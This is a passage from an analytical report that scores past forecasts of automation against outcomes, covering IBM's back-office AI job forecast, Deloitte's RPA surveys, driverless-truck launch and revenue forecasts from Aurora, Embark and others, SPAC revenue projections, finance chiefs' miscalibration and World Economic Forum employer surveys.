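IBM's total headcount is a misleading measure of whether Krishna's forecast held up. It rose from about 260,000 when he made the forecast to 270,300 in the 2024 annual report, but he said the savings from AI had paid for more programmers and salespeople. IBM began laying off thousands of people in November 2025 (Fore, 2025, *IBM's CEO admits Gen Z's hiring nightmare is real*), but the layoffs don't show that AI replaced all of those workers.

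IBM's more recent figures are in dollars. *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy* (Knight, 2026) reports that IBM had achieved productivity gains of $4.5 billion over three years and expected the figure to reach $5.5 billion in 2026, partly for reinvestment in growth. A company can save money by paying less for software or finishing work sooner, so these gains can't be converted into a number of jobs replaced. Scoring Krishna's forecast in 2028 would require IBM to publish how many of the original 26,000 roles remain and why the others no longer exist.

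### The scores

Deloitte's two 2017 forecasts count as one in the pooled results because they extend the same trend.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Evidence about the outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2017: 72 percent started with RPA by September 2019 | Adoption | 58 percent in May 2019 and 73 percent in mid-2020, counting any automation | Magnitude ratio 0.8, or 0.3 for the increase; slip ratio at most 1.4 for any automation, at least 1.4 for RPA alone |
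| Deloitte, 2017: near-universal use by September 2022 | Adoption | In 2021–22, about 71 percent used any automation and 53 percent used RPA | Magnitude ratio about 0.8 for any automation, 0.6 for RPA |
| Deloitte, 2019: average cost cut of 22 percent where companies automate | Savings, outside the four kinds | 32 percent in 2021–22 at organisations past the pilot stage | Magnitude ratio about 1.5 |
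| Deloitte, 2020: 94 percent of automating organisations use RPA by 2023 | Adoption | 74 percent in 2021–22 | Unscored; no count for 2023 |
| Pandit, 2017: 30 percent of bank jobs gone by September 2022 | Workforce | No matching industry count; Deutsche Bank down 13 percent | Unscored |
| Forese, 2018: up to half of 20,000 Citi operations roles gone by mid-2023 | Workforce | No separate count; total workforce steady | Unscored |
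| Krishna, 2023: 30 percent of 26,000 IBM back-office roles replaced by May 2028 | Workforce | A few hundred human resources jobs by May 2025 | Not yet due |

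## Self-driving truck launch dates and revenue forecasts

Launch dates for driverless trucks should be easier to score than the number of back-office jobs a bank has automated, because a truck either has a person in the cab or doesn't. Yet even the best-documented launch has two defensible dates, almost 15 months apart.

### Aurora's launch date

Aurora Innovation develops the software and sensors that drive trucks built by other companies. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, had led Google's self-driving car project, so few people knew the technology better. In the July 2021 presentation for its SPAC merger, Aurora (2021) told investors that it expected to start earning revenue in late 2023 from a fleet of 20 driverless trucks that it would own and run itself. It expected to have about $2.5 billion in cash after the merger, which it believed would pay for development through launch.

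Aurora then moved its launch date at least twice. As of November 2022, it planned to launch by the end of 2024 (Aurora, 2022), and in October 2024 it postponed the launch to April 2025. On 1 May 2025 it announced that it was hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat.

A couple of weeks later, Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora agreed, saying that the request concerned prototype parts in Paccar's trucks and that the observers would not drive. Because observers have to be paid, the trucks no longer offered the saving that makes driverless freight attractive.

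Aurora worked around the problem by buying trucks from another manufacturer, International, and having the engineering company Roush fit them with Aurora's equipment. In February 2026, Aurora planned to start running without observers in the second quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026). The new trucks entered service on the Dallas–Houston route in July, about three weeks after the quarter ended.

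Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports that Aurora's new trucks have no one behind the wheel. That wording doesn't rule out an observer in the passenger seat, but a photograph with the article shows both front seats empty. Aurora had also told investors in its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that the new trucks would run without an observer.

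The slip ratio depends on which launch counts. The forecast date, the end of 2023, was 2.46 years after the presentation on 15 July 2021. The Dallas–Houston launch came 3.79 years after the presentation, a ratio of 1.5, and the trucks with empty cabs came after 5.02 years, a ratio of 2.0. The same calculation works for Aurora's two later dates.

| Forecast made | Launch date forecast | Slip ratio if May 2025 counts | Slip ratio if July 2026 counts |
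|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | End of 2023 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| November 2022 | End of 2024 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| October 2024 | End of April 2025 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The higher ratio seems more accurate, although both are worth recording. Aurora promised trucks without drivers, and most investors in 2021 would have pictured an empty cab. The forecast also specified 20 trucks, but Aurora had only five in October 2025 and first passed 20 some time in 2026. The lower ratio relies on a fair reading of the promise, that an observer who never touches the controls isn't a driver.

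The last row of the table shows why the size of a forecasting error needs careful reading when the lead time is short. Aurora made that forecast only six months ahead, so it was either right or wrong by a factor of 3.5, depending on whether a truck with an observer on board counts as driverless.

### Two hundred trucks by the end of 2026

Aurora has met the first of its recent fleet-size forecasts. In October 2025 Urmson expected the fleet to grow from five trucks to ten by the end of the year and to hundreds by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) confirms that the fleet reached ten in December, though Aurora then cut it back to free capacity for testing new routes.

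On 29 July 2026 Urmson told analysts that 25 trucks were operating. Only "a handful" were the new International trucks, and the rest were presumably older. He expected to have 20 to 25 International trucks by the end of September and a couple of hundred trucks in total by the end of December.

The production plan would allow an eightfold increase in five months, implausible as that sounds. Aurora (2026) expected Roush to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. That is about 83 a month, so Roush could supply the missing 175 in a little over two months. This leaves less than a month for delays before the forecast falls due on 31 December 2026, and each truck still has to be made ready for the road after leaving the workshop.

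Hirschbach Motor Lines, a freight carrier, plans to put 500 Aurora-equipped trucks into service in 2027 and 2028, according to the Chinese financial news report *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (中财网, 2026). That report calls the deal a memorandum of understanding, whereas *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) calls it an agreement to purchase the vehicles. A scorer should use the weaker wording, because a customer can usually withdraw from a memorandum.

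### Aurora's revenue forecast

The 2021 presentation also included revenue forecasts for each year to 2027. Forecast revenue for the first two years was mostly fees from development partners, so a fair test starts with 2024, the first full year in which Aurora expected to run driverless trucks.

| Year | Forecast revenue | Outcome | Magnitude ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $31 million | No driverless service yet | 0 |
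| 2025 | $123 million | About $3 million | 0.02 |
| 2026 | $622 million | $14 million to $16 million expected | About 0.02 |
| 2027 | $2,012 million | Not yet due | – |

Aurora's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $2 million. The company's own full-year estimate, as reported by 中财网, depends on revenue of $8 million in the last quarter alone.

Nearly all the error came from overestimating the number of miles. In 2021 Aurora forecast that its trucks would drive 952 million miles in 2026 and bring in $580 million, or about 61 cents a mile. 中财网 reports that Aurora now aims to charge more than $2 a mile when it provides the full service, and more than 85 cents when the customer runs the trucks. Both targets are above the forecast price. But at $2 a mile, revenue of $15 million would mean 7.5 million miles, less than 1 percent of the forecast.

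A magnitude ratio of 0.02 looks far worse than a slip ratio of 2.0, though the two scores largely reflect the same delay. Aurora originally forecast that its revenue would grow about fourfold in 2025 and fivefold in 2026. The $15 million it now expects for 2026 falls between its original forecasts for 2023 ($4 million) and 2024 ($31 million), which puts it about two and a half years behind schedule. Because the forecast growth was so steep, that delay is enough to remove 98 percent of the revenue forecast for 2026. Any forecast of very fast growth will score badly on magnitude after even a modest delay.

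Aurora's revenue may be following its 2021 forecast with that delay. In October 2026 the company expected its 2027 revenue to be 150 percent higher than late in 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). That would be about $80 million if the baseline is the $8 million quarter at an annual rate, or about $200 million if it is the roughly $80 million a year that Aurora expects 200 trucks to earn. Either figure would be at most a tenth of the 2021 forecast.

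Aurora forecast its losses much better than its revenue. It expected to lose $808 million in 2025 before interest, tax and depreciation, and it reported a loss of $816 million. The two figures measure losses differently, so the close match is partly luck. But losses were also easier to forecast, because Aurora could decide how many engineers to employ but not when they would finish their work.

Investors had reason to care about the distant years because the merger valued Aurora's business at $10.6 billion, which the presentation described as 5.3 times its forecast revenue for 2027. The presentation also warned that the technology might take longer than projected and that later figures were less certain. These warnings were sensible but gave no alternative dates or amounts, so they don't change the score.

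### Embark's revenue forecast

Embark, a competitor that went public the same year, made far bolder forecasts. It planned to launch in 2024 and forecast revenue of $867 million for that year and $2.77 billion for 2025, which would have required about 6,500 trucks. It never launched a driverless service. In 2023 Applied Intuition, which makes software for testing vehicles, bought Embark for about $71 million. Embark had been valued at around $5 billion at its merger. Both revenue forecasts have a magnitude ratio of 0.

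Comparing Embark's forecasts with Aurora's would have been useful in 2021, before anyone knew the outcome. The two companies were developing similar technology for the same customers and planned to launch within about a year of each other. Yet Embark forecast 28 times as much revenue as Aurora for 2024 and 23 times as much for 2025. The insiders disagreed so widely that an investor could not have relied on inside knowledge in general, even if one company had been right. Aurora, the more cautious of the two, was also much too optimistic.

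### The other developers

Otto, founded in 2016, became famous that October when its truck carried a load of beer about 120 miles through Colorado while the driver sat in the sleeping compartment. Uber, which had bought Otto two months earlier, closed the truck programme in 2018. No precise launch date from Otto's founders is readily available to check against the outcome.

In June 2019, a Starsky Robotics truck drove about nine miles on a Florida highway with nobody aboard, and remote operators helped it at the start and end of the trip. Starsky closed in early 2020 without offering a regular driverless service.

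TuSimple's capability claim succeeded, but its launch claim failed. The company had planned a highway run without a driver by the end of 2021, and that December its truck drove 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix with nobody on board, for a slip ratio of about 1. In July 2020, TuSimple and the truck maker Navistar had also announced plans to produce self-driving trucks by 2024. They ended the partnership in 2022, and TuSimple later closed its American business and turned to animation and video games. An investor who took the Tucson run as proof that the commercial launch was on schedule would have been wrong.

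Waymo's truck unit was more careful about dates. In early 2022 Waymo and the carrier J.B. Hunt said they hoped to haul freight without drivers in Texas within a few years, a forecast too vague to score as right or wrong. Waymo put trucks aside in 2023 to focus on robotaxis, without having launched a truck service.

Kodiak, whose founder also co-founded Otto, has a mixed record. In January 2024 it planned to start driverless runs between Dallas and Houston that year. It instead began with trucks that carry sand on private roads in the Texas oilfields, where Atlas Energy Solutions had ten by autumn 2025. The highway launch had not happened by September 2026, when Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that it was on track for the end of the year. As of that September, the slip ratio for the 2024 forecast was at least 2.7.

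Kodiak had completed 93 percent of its *safety case*, the structured argument and evidence that a truck is safe enough to run without a driver, according to the same article. The percentage is a poor guide to the time left, since the last items may be the hardest. But the forecast launch date has held steady for most of a year. In late 2025, Kodiak already expected to launch in the second half of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

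The established truck makers have tended to name later dates. In January 2019 Daimler said it would bring highly automated trucks to the road within a decade, and that year it bought a majority stake in Torc, a self-driving truck developer. The two companies have since aimed for a commercial launch in 2027, so neither date has passed. Volvo plans to start driverless operations with Aurora's system in the first quarter of 2027. Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that his company did not yet plan to remove drivers from its self-driving trucks.

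Tesla's Semi is an electric truck with a driver, though it is often listed with self-driving trucks. Elon Musk, who has also missed many dates for self-driving cars, presented it in November 2017, when Tesla planned to start production in 2019. Tesla delivered the first trucks in December 2022, a slip ratio of 2.4. That is worse than Aurora's, even though Tesla did not have to replace the driver. So some of the delay in self-driving trucks may come from the ordinary difficulty of putting a new truck into production.

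### Leaving out the companies that closed

Five of the eight self-driving truck developers described here, excluding Tesla, have stopped: Otto, Starsky, TuSimple, Embark and Waymo's truck unit. Aurora, Kodiak and Torc are still going. Someone who compiled a record in 2026 by asking current developers about their past forecasts would miss most of the failures.

The dates that four of the developers named for launching highway trucks have passed. Dividing the time elapsed so far by the lead time, the usual way to handle open forecasts, gives strange results for the two developers that closed.

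| Developer | Launch date forecast | Minimum based on elapsed time | Treated as never if the company closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 2024 | At least 1.4 | Never |
| Embark | 2024 | At least 1.5 | Never |
| Aurora | End of 2023 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Kodiak | 2024 | At least 2.7 | At least 2.7 |

The companies that gave up are more accurately ranked as never delivering, below every company that might still launch. The third column makes them look less late than the one that delivered. Their minimum delays will keep rising, but nobody is still working to fulfil their forecasts.

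The result depends on whether the record includes companies that haven't launched. If it includes only highway launches that happened, Aurora is the only entry, and it took twice as long as forecast. If it includes all four companies, only Aurora has launched, and the median outcome lies somewhere between Kodiak's, at least 2.7 times the forecast time, and never launching. Using Aurora alone would encourage people to double any developer's forecast time and overlook the risk that the company fails before it launches.

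The forecasts were about when a company would have trucks on sale or in service, so a date counts as missed even if the company closed for reasons unrelated to its technology. TuSimple, for example, had bitter fights on its board, and start-ups found it much harder to raise money after 2021. A carrier that had planned its hiring around Embark's launch would still have had no self-driving trucks in 2024. A scorer who wanted to judge only the technology could instead apply Embark's date to the whole industry, in which case Aurora's 2025 or 2026 launch would have fulfilled it.

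### Why highway driving was hard

Trucks looked easier to automate than other vehicles because, as Paxton points out, the job is mostly driving down a highway along a known route. In a presentation, Aurora said it chose to start with trucks rather than robotaxis because highway routes were consistent and busy and freight doesn't need a comfortable ride. It also acknowledged that highway trucking was infeasible without long-range sensors.

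The reason is stopping distance:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes engage, and *a* is the deceleration. A loaded truck travelling at 65 miles an hour (29 metres per second), with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared on a dry road, needs about 134 metres to stop. If a wet road halves its deceleration, it needs about 240 metres. A robotaxi travelling at 30 miles an hour and decelerating at 7 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres.

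The truck therefore has to recognise a hazard five to ten times as far away, where a strip of tyre or a person in dark clothing takes up a tiny part of the camera image. It can't brake for every doubtful object, because braking hard for a plastic bag can cause a crash behind it. A confused robotaxi can often pull over on a quiet street, but a truck that stops in a traffic lane at night is a serious hazard.

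The second difficulty was rare events. A truck that handles 99.9 percent of situations correctly would still be far too dangerous. When Starsky closed, its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that each improvement in the AI cost more than the last, because the remaining errors involved situations so unusual that examples were hard to collect. A forecaster who extrapolated from rapid progress on ordinary driving would have expected success too early.

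Proving that a truck is safe also takes an enormous amount of driving. Aurora cited figures of about half a million reported crashes a year involving large trucks in the United States and 300 billion miles of truck traffic, or one crash for every 600,000 miles. By June 2026 Aurora's trucks had driven about 440,000 miles without a driver, and the company reported no collisions attributable to its system. At the average crash rate, an ordinary fleet would have about a 48% chance of covering that distance without any crash (e^−0.73 ≈ 0.48). Aurora's record is therefore weak evidence that its trucks are safer than human drivers, and almost no evidence about fatal crashes, which are roughly a hundred times rarer. Developers also have to rely on simulations, track tests and engineering analysis, and it is hard to predict how long that work will take.

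The third difficulty was that the truck itself needed backup systems. In a normal truck, the driver is the backup if the power steering or a brake controller fails. A driverless truck needs a second system that can take over at once. If brake controllers fail once every 100,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 trucks that each drive 4,000 hours a year would have 40 failures a year. If every truck had two independent controllers, the chance of the second failing in the same hour as the first would be one in 100,000, so a truck in the fleet would lose both about once in 2,500 years.

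That calculation works only if the two controllers are independent. If they share a power supply, one fault can disable both. The truck makers and their suppliers had to design and test this equipment, so a company could have its software ready and still have no suitable truck. Paccar's request for observers is the clearest example. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reports that Aurora expects to need its third generation of hardware, due to enter production in 2027, before it can equip tens of thousands of trucks.

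Some obstacles were regulatory. American rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway to put out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. In 2024 regulators refused to let developers use flashing beacons on the cab instead, but in October 2025 they allowed Aurora to do so. The Dallas–Houston launch came before that approval, so the rule can't explain the missed launch dates, though it could have made a large fleet more expensive to run.

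### Drivers' jobs

Forecasts about truck drivers' jobs came mostly from outside the industry. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, published scenarios in which driverless trucks made up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million driving jobs in the United States and Europe unnecessary by 2030. The same year Goldman Sachs estimated that self-driving vehicles could eventually eliminate 300,000 American driving jobs of all kinds a year at the peak. The 4.4 million figure assumes a rapid rollout and can't be checked until 2030, and the Goldman Sachs estimate has no date.

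The number of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers rose roughly 20 percent between May 2016 and May 2023, from about 1.7 million to just over 2 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth reflects demand for freight. It can't be used to estimate how many jobs driverless trucks remove, because none were in regular highway service during those years.

Even the 200 trucks Aurora forecasts for the end of 2026 could do the work of only about 400 drivers, or 0.02 percent of the occupation. Aurora expects them to bring in $80 million a year at $2 a mile, which implies about 200,000 miles per truck. A human long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year.

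Aurora's 2021 presentation could have calmed some of the fears at the time. Under the plan, Aurora's trucks would have driven 2.5 percent of the miles covered by American tractor-trailers by the end of 2027, roughly the work of 50,000 drivers. Its highest scenario for 2030 was 12.5 percent. Other developers would have added to these shares, but a leading company's most hopeful plan didn't involve replacing most drivers by 2030.

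Aurora instead stressed a shortage of drivers. It cited an industry projection that the shortage would grow from 60,000 to 160,000 by 2028. If so, the first driverless trucks would fill vacancies. It also cited annual staff turnover of 92 percent at large carriers, which suggests part of the shortage comes from people leaving jobs they dislike. Better pay or hours might fill those vacancies too.

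It is too early to call the workforce forecasts wrong, but the launches they depended on came years late. If self-driving trucks now spread quickly on highways, the effect on drivers could still come in the 2030s. In that case, the delay would have given drivers more time to prepare but would not have made their jobs more secure in the long run.

### The scores

Aurora's launch dates and revenue forecasts count as one forecast in the pooled results because they all depended on the same system being ready. Embark's forecasts also count as one.

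| Forecast | Kind of claim | Evidence about the outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2021: driverless trucks in service by end of 2023 | Launch | Launched May 2025; no observers from July 2026 | Slip ratio 1.5 or 2.0 |
| Aurora, 2021: revenue of $622 million in 2026 | Revenue, outside the four kinds | $14 million to $16 million expected | Magnitude ratio about 0.02 |
| Aurora, 2025: ten driverless trucks by end of 2025 | Adoption | Ten in December 2025, counting trucks with observers | Slip ratio about 1 |
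| Aurora, 2026: 200 driverless trucks by end of 2026 | Adoption | 25 trucks on 29 July 2026 | Not yet due |
| Embark, 2021: launch in 2024 | Launch | Sold in 2023 | Never |
| Embark, 2021: revenue of $867 million in 2024 and $2.77 billion in 2025 | Revenue, outside the four kinds | No driverless service | Magnitude ratio 0 |
| TuSimple: highway run without a driver by end of 2021 | Capability | 80-mile run in December 2021 | Slip ratio about 1 |
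| TuSimple, 2020: self-driving trucks in production by 2024 | Launch | Partnership ended in 2022; American business closed | Never |
| Kodiak, 2024: Dallas–Houston launch in 2024 | Launch | Not launched by September 2026 | Slip ratio at least 2.7 |
| Kodiak, 2025: highway launch by end of 2026 | Launch | Described as on track in September 2026 | Not yet due |
| Daimler and Torc: commercial launch in 2027 | Launch | – | Not yet due |
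| Tesla, 2017: Semi in production in 2019 | Launch of a truck with a driver | First deliveries in December 2022 | Slip ratio 2.4 |
| Otto, Starsky and Waymo's truck unit | No launch date precise enough to score | All three stopped without a regular driverless service | Unscored; never delivered |
| International Transport Forum, 2017: up to 4.4 million driving jobs unnecessary by 2030 | Workforce | US truck-driver jobs up about 20 percent from 2016 to 2023 | Not yet due |

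## The four records together, and larger studies of business forecasts

The records for offshoring, call centres, robotic process automation (RPA) and self-driving trucks contain 14 scored forecasts. The table groups them by kind of claim. It leaves out Lyft's robotaxi forecasts, which served as a worked example and came from an article about why driverless cars had disappointed. AT&T's forecast appears under both launch and workforce, and Aurora's and Embark's under both launch and revenue, so the rows add up to 17.

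| Kind of claim | Forecasts scored | Slip ratio | Magnitude ratio | Still open | On time or better | Due, but no data to score them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | About 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Launch | 6 | 1 to never; middle at least 2.5 | – | 1, plus 2 abandoned | 1 | 0 |
| Adoption | 3 | 1 to at least 1.4; middle about 1.4 | 0.15 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Workforce | 4 | 1 to at least 2.6; too few for a middle | 0.06 to 1 | At least 1 | 1 | 4 |
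| Revenue or savings | 3 | – | 0 to 1.5 | 1, plus 1 abandoned | 1 | 0 |

Launches ran furthest behind forecast. From best to worst, the six are AT&T (about 1), Aurora (up to 2.0), Tesla's Semi (2.4), Kodiak (at least 2.7), and Embark and TuSimple, which never launched. The median falls between Tesla and Kodiak.

The adoption row includes a new slip ratio for Gartner's 85 percent forecast. On the strict reading, that forecast was still far from coming true in December 2023, when at least 1.3 times its lead time had passed.

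The workforce row matters most to someone choosing a career, but it has the weakest evidence. Four workforce forecasts have scores, and another four came due without anyone counting the jobs. The scores run from 0.06 for the Tata Consultancy Services forecast to about 1 for AT&T's. Most of the scored forecasts were exaggerated, but the scores vary too widely to give a usable number for how much.

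Four of the 14 forecasts came true on time or proved too cautious: AT&T's, TuSimple's highway run, Aurora's ten trucks and the cost savings that executives told Deloitte they expected. Nine were late or fell short. Forrester's offshoring forecast for 2005 could belong in either group.

### How much depends on the trucks

The 14 forecasts overlap too much to count as 14 independent tests. They come from ten organisations and four waves, and half are about trucks. TuSimple, Embark, Aurora and Kodiak all needed the same kind of technology to work, and all found it harder to raise money from investors after 2021. If one was late, the others probably would be too.

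Removing the worst forecast, Embark's, changes the median slip ratio for launches only slightly, to 2.4, and removing TuSimple's as well brings it to 2.2. Removing the whole truck record leaves only AT&T's launch, which was on time. The finding that launches take more than twice as long as forecast therefore comes from a single, difficult industry.

The evidence is stronger that changes were smaller than forecast. Outside trucking, seven forecasts have a magnitude ratio, and the median ratio is between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on how many jobs had actually moved abroad by 2005. The median would be lower if Deloitte's adoption forecast were judged by the increase it predicted, because most of that increase had not happened by the deadline.

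The four records also remain biased towards forecasts bold enough to attract reporters or investors. Researchers who collect every forecast of a given type avoid much of that problem.

### Revenue projections in SPAC mergers

Aurora and Embark published revenue projections as part of their SPAC mergers. Companies rarely publish projections for an ordinary initial public offering (IPO) in the United States. One likely reason is that American law gave merging companies some protection from lawsuits over forward-looking statements but excluded IPOs.

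In *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues examined SPAC mergers from 2004 through 2021. Four-fifths of the companies gave at least one projection, and the projections looked nearly four years ahead on average. Only 35 percent of the companies whose revenue could be checked by the time of the study had met or beaten their revenue projections. The share was lower for projections that looked further ahead.

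That 35 percent may still be too high. Most of the mergers were recent, so the projections that had come due were disproportionately short-term, and companies are more likely to meet those. The check also required revenue figures from after the merger, so it might have left out companies that collapsed before publishing any.

To include projections that were not yet due, the researchers compared the projected growth with other companies' past growth. The SPAC companies projected average revenue growth of 116 percent a year. Recently listed IPO companies had grown by 41 percent a year, and a matched sample of public companies by 36 percent. To meet the average five-year projection, a company would have needed to grow faster than about 97 percent of the IPO companies.

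That threefold difference in growth rates compounds into a larger difference in revenue. At 116 percent a year, revenue multiplies by almost 22 in four years, whereas at 41 percent it multiplies by about four. A company that made the average projection and then grew like the average IPO company would have a magnitude ratio of about 0.18 in the fourth year. No single company follows both averages, but the calculation suggests that Aurora's ratio of 0.02 was an extreme case of a common error.

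In *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?*, Dambra, Even-Tov and George compared the revenue projections in investor presentations for 142 SPAC mergers from 2010 to 2020 with the companies' revenue over the following two years. The projections were too high on average, and the bias was larger for companies that projected faster growth. The bolder of two SPAC projections therefore needs a larger discount, which would have been useful to know when comparing Embark with Aurora in 2021.

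When companies projected higher growth, their share prices rose more around the announcement, and small investors traded more heavily, though institutions did not. But over the next two years, the companies with the highest projections had the worst share returns.

Both sides of a SPAC deal have a reason to exaggerate. Dambra and colleagues point out that the sponsors who set up the shell company are paid only if the merger goes through, and the company being bought gets a better price if its future looks brighter. Sponsors typically have two years to complete a deal, according to the Foster School of Business' *SPAC-ulation?*.

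The companies' behavior after the merger also suggests that the setting mattered. Blankespoor and colleagues found that only 38 percent gave any forecast in the following year, and those forecasts looked ahead an average of about seven months. Most executives who had projected revenue four years ahead did not forecast even the next year's. They knew as much about the business as before, but they no longer needed shareholders to approve a deal.

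These two studies cover overlapping periods, so they are not fully independent of each other. They are also not fully independent of the truck record, because Aurora and Embark each went public through a merger in 2021. Both studies cover young companies when they most needed investors. An AI company seeking tens of billions of dollars may be in a similar position, unlike a bank forecasting its own headcount.

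### Finance chiefs and the stock market

An executive's forecast can be wrong in two ways that need different corrections. Optimism skews the central estimate, while overprecision makes the range around it too narrow, even if the estimate itself is right. When an executive gives only a single date, such as "by 2028", readers can't check for overprecision because there is no range to judge.

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, measured overprecision by asking American finance chiefs to forecast the stock market. In 40 quarterly surveys from 2001 to 2011, respondents gave their expected return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If these ranges were well calibrated, the actual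 return would have landed between the two figures 80 percent of the time.

The actual return fell within the finance chiefs' ranges 36.3 percent of the time. Their average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, but the middle 80 percent of past annual returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4 percent of the finance chiefs gave a range that wide. Even in the calmest quarters, the return fell within the range only 59 percent of the time.

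*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up covering surveys up to 2017, found that the finance chiefs' average forecast and the average actual return were both about 5.0 percent, so they were not being optimistic overall. But their ranges had become even less reliable. From late 2011, the ranges contained the actual return only 24 percent of the time, which lowered the figure for the whole period to 31.5 percent.

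Experience helped little. Finance chiefs whose range had missed the actual result widened their next one by about 2 percentage points, although the average range was nearly 30 points too narrow. They widened their ranges less after each further miss, and by the ninth they didn't widen them at all. A long career therefore doesn't guarantee that an executive's confidence is justified.

Ben-David and colleagues found that the finance chiefs who gave the narrowest ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects, which weakens the objection that forecasting shares is not their job. The low response rate, 5 to 8 percent, is a more serious weakness, since people who enjoy making forecasts may be more likely to answer. The finance chiefs also did not have to forecast a new technology, which has no century of past returns from which to judge how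 wide the range should be.

Given these results, adding years to every executive forecast would be a mistake. Suppose a company's launch dates are right on average, but half its products arrive two years early and half two years late. Doubling every lead time would make its forecasts worse. Customers would be better off with the original date and a range wide enough to cover those errors. SPAC companies' forecasts probably need both lower central estimates and ranges, because their current estimates are too high and investors usually see only one number for each year.

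### The World Economic Forum's employer surveys

The World Economic Forum regularly asks large employers how much of their work is done by machines and how much they expect will be in a few years. Most of these employers buy automation rather than sell it, so they have less reason than a truck developer to exaggerate. The repeated surveys also let researchers compare an old forecast with a later answer to roughly the same question.

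| Survey | Machines' share at the time | Share expected later |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022; 52% by 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22% mainly machines, 30% people and machines together | Each of these, and people alone, at about a third by 2030 |

The figure for 2018 and the forecast made that year for 2022 come from the World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), which drew on more than 300 companies. It gave the 2025 forecast only as "more than half". The exact figure of 52 percent comes from the Star Tribune's *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025*.

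In the survey published in April 2023, a few months after the forecast for 2022 fell due, employers reported that machines were doing 34 percent of the work. The forecast was 42 percent, so the magnitude ratio is 0.81. As with Deloitte's RPA survey, comparing the increases is a stricter test. Employers expected a rise of 13 percentage points and reported a rise of 5, a ratio of 0.4.

Employers' expectations for 2025 had changed little by 2020. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) said people and machines would reach "parity" by 2025 and presented this as confirming the 2018 result. Agreement between two surveys is weak confirmation when the respondents could share the same mistake. *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) found that the machines' share had risen by only one percentage point since 2020, when employers had expected it to reach 47 percent in five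 years.

In 2023 employers lowered their forecast to 42 percent by 2027, the same share they had originally expected by 2022. Even the lower forecast required progress of about two percentage points a year, nearly double the average since 2018. If the slower pace had continued, the share would have reached 42 percent around 2030, giving the original forecast a slip ratio of nearly 3. But the 2023 survey came only months after ChatGPT's release, so the slow years before it may be a poor guide to the years after.

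The forecasts for 2025 can't be scored, because the survey question changed when they came due. Employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) could say that people and machines did a task together, and they put 30 percent of tasks in that new category. If none of this shared work counts as machine work, machines' share in 2025 was 22 percent and the 2018 forecast has a magnitude ratio of 0.4. If all of it counts, the share was 52 percent, as forecast. If half counts, the share was 37 percent and the ratio is 0.7, which fits the earlier trend, but nobody knows how the employers would have split it.

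The earlier surveys are not perfectly comparable either. The 2018 edition refers to hours of work and the 2023 edition to tasks, and the companies taking part changed. The 2023 edition covered 803 companies in 45 economies, compared with 20 economies in 2018. Few companies measure the share of work done by machines, so most respondents were probably estimating the present as well as the future. A one-point difference between surveys therefore means very little, but the gap between 34% and 42% is harder to dismiss.

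The surveys' job forecasts are much less certain than their task forecasts. In 2018 the companies expected to lose 984,000 jobs and gain 1.74 million by 2022. The World Economic Forum multiplied those figures by about 76 to cover large firms across the 20 economies, giving the widely reported 75 million jobs displaced and 133 million created. No statistical agency counts jobs displaced by "a shift in the division of labour between humans, machines and algorithms", so neither forecast can be checked against what happened.

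### Long-range technology forecasts

Some lists of technology forecasts, by contrast, did well. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment that would exist by 2020. The five groups of sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists then rated how far each forecast had come true, from 0 to 1.

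The average score was 0.76, a good result for forecasts made at least 20 years ahead. Scores depended strongly on the type of technology, averaging 0.87 for sensing, communications and other information technology, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar divide in a much older list. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. About 80 percent of their computing and communications forecasts proved correct, compared with less than half in the other fields.

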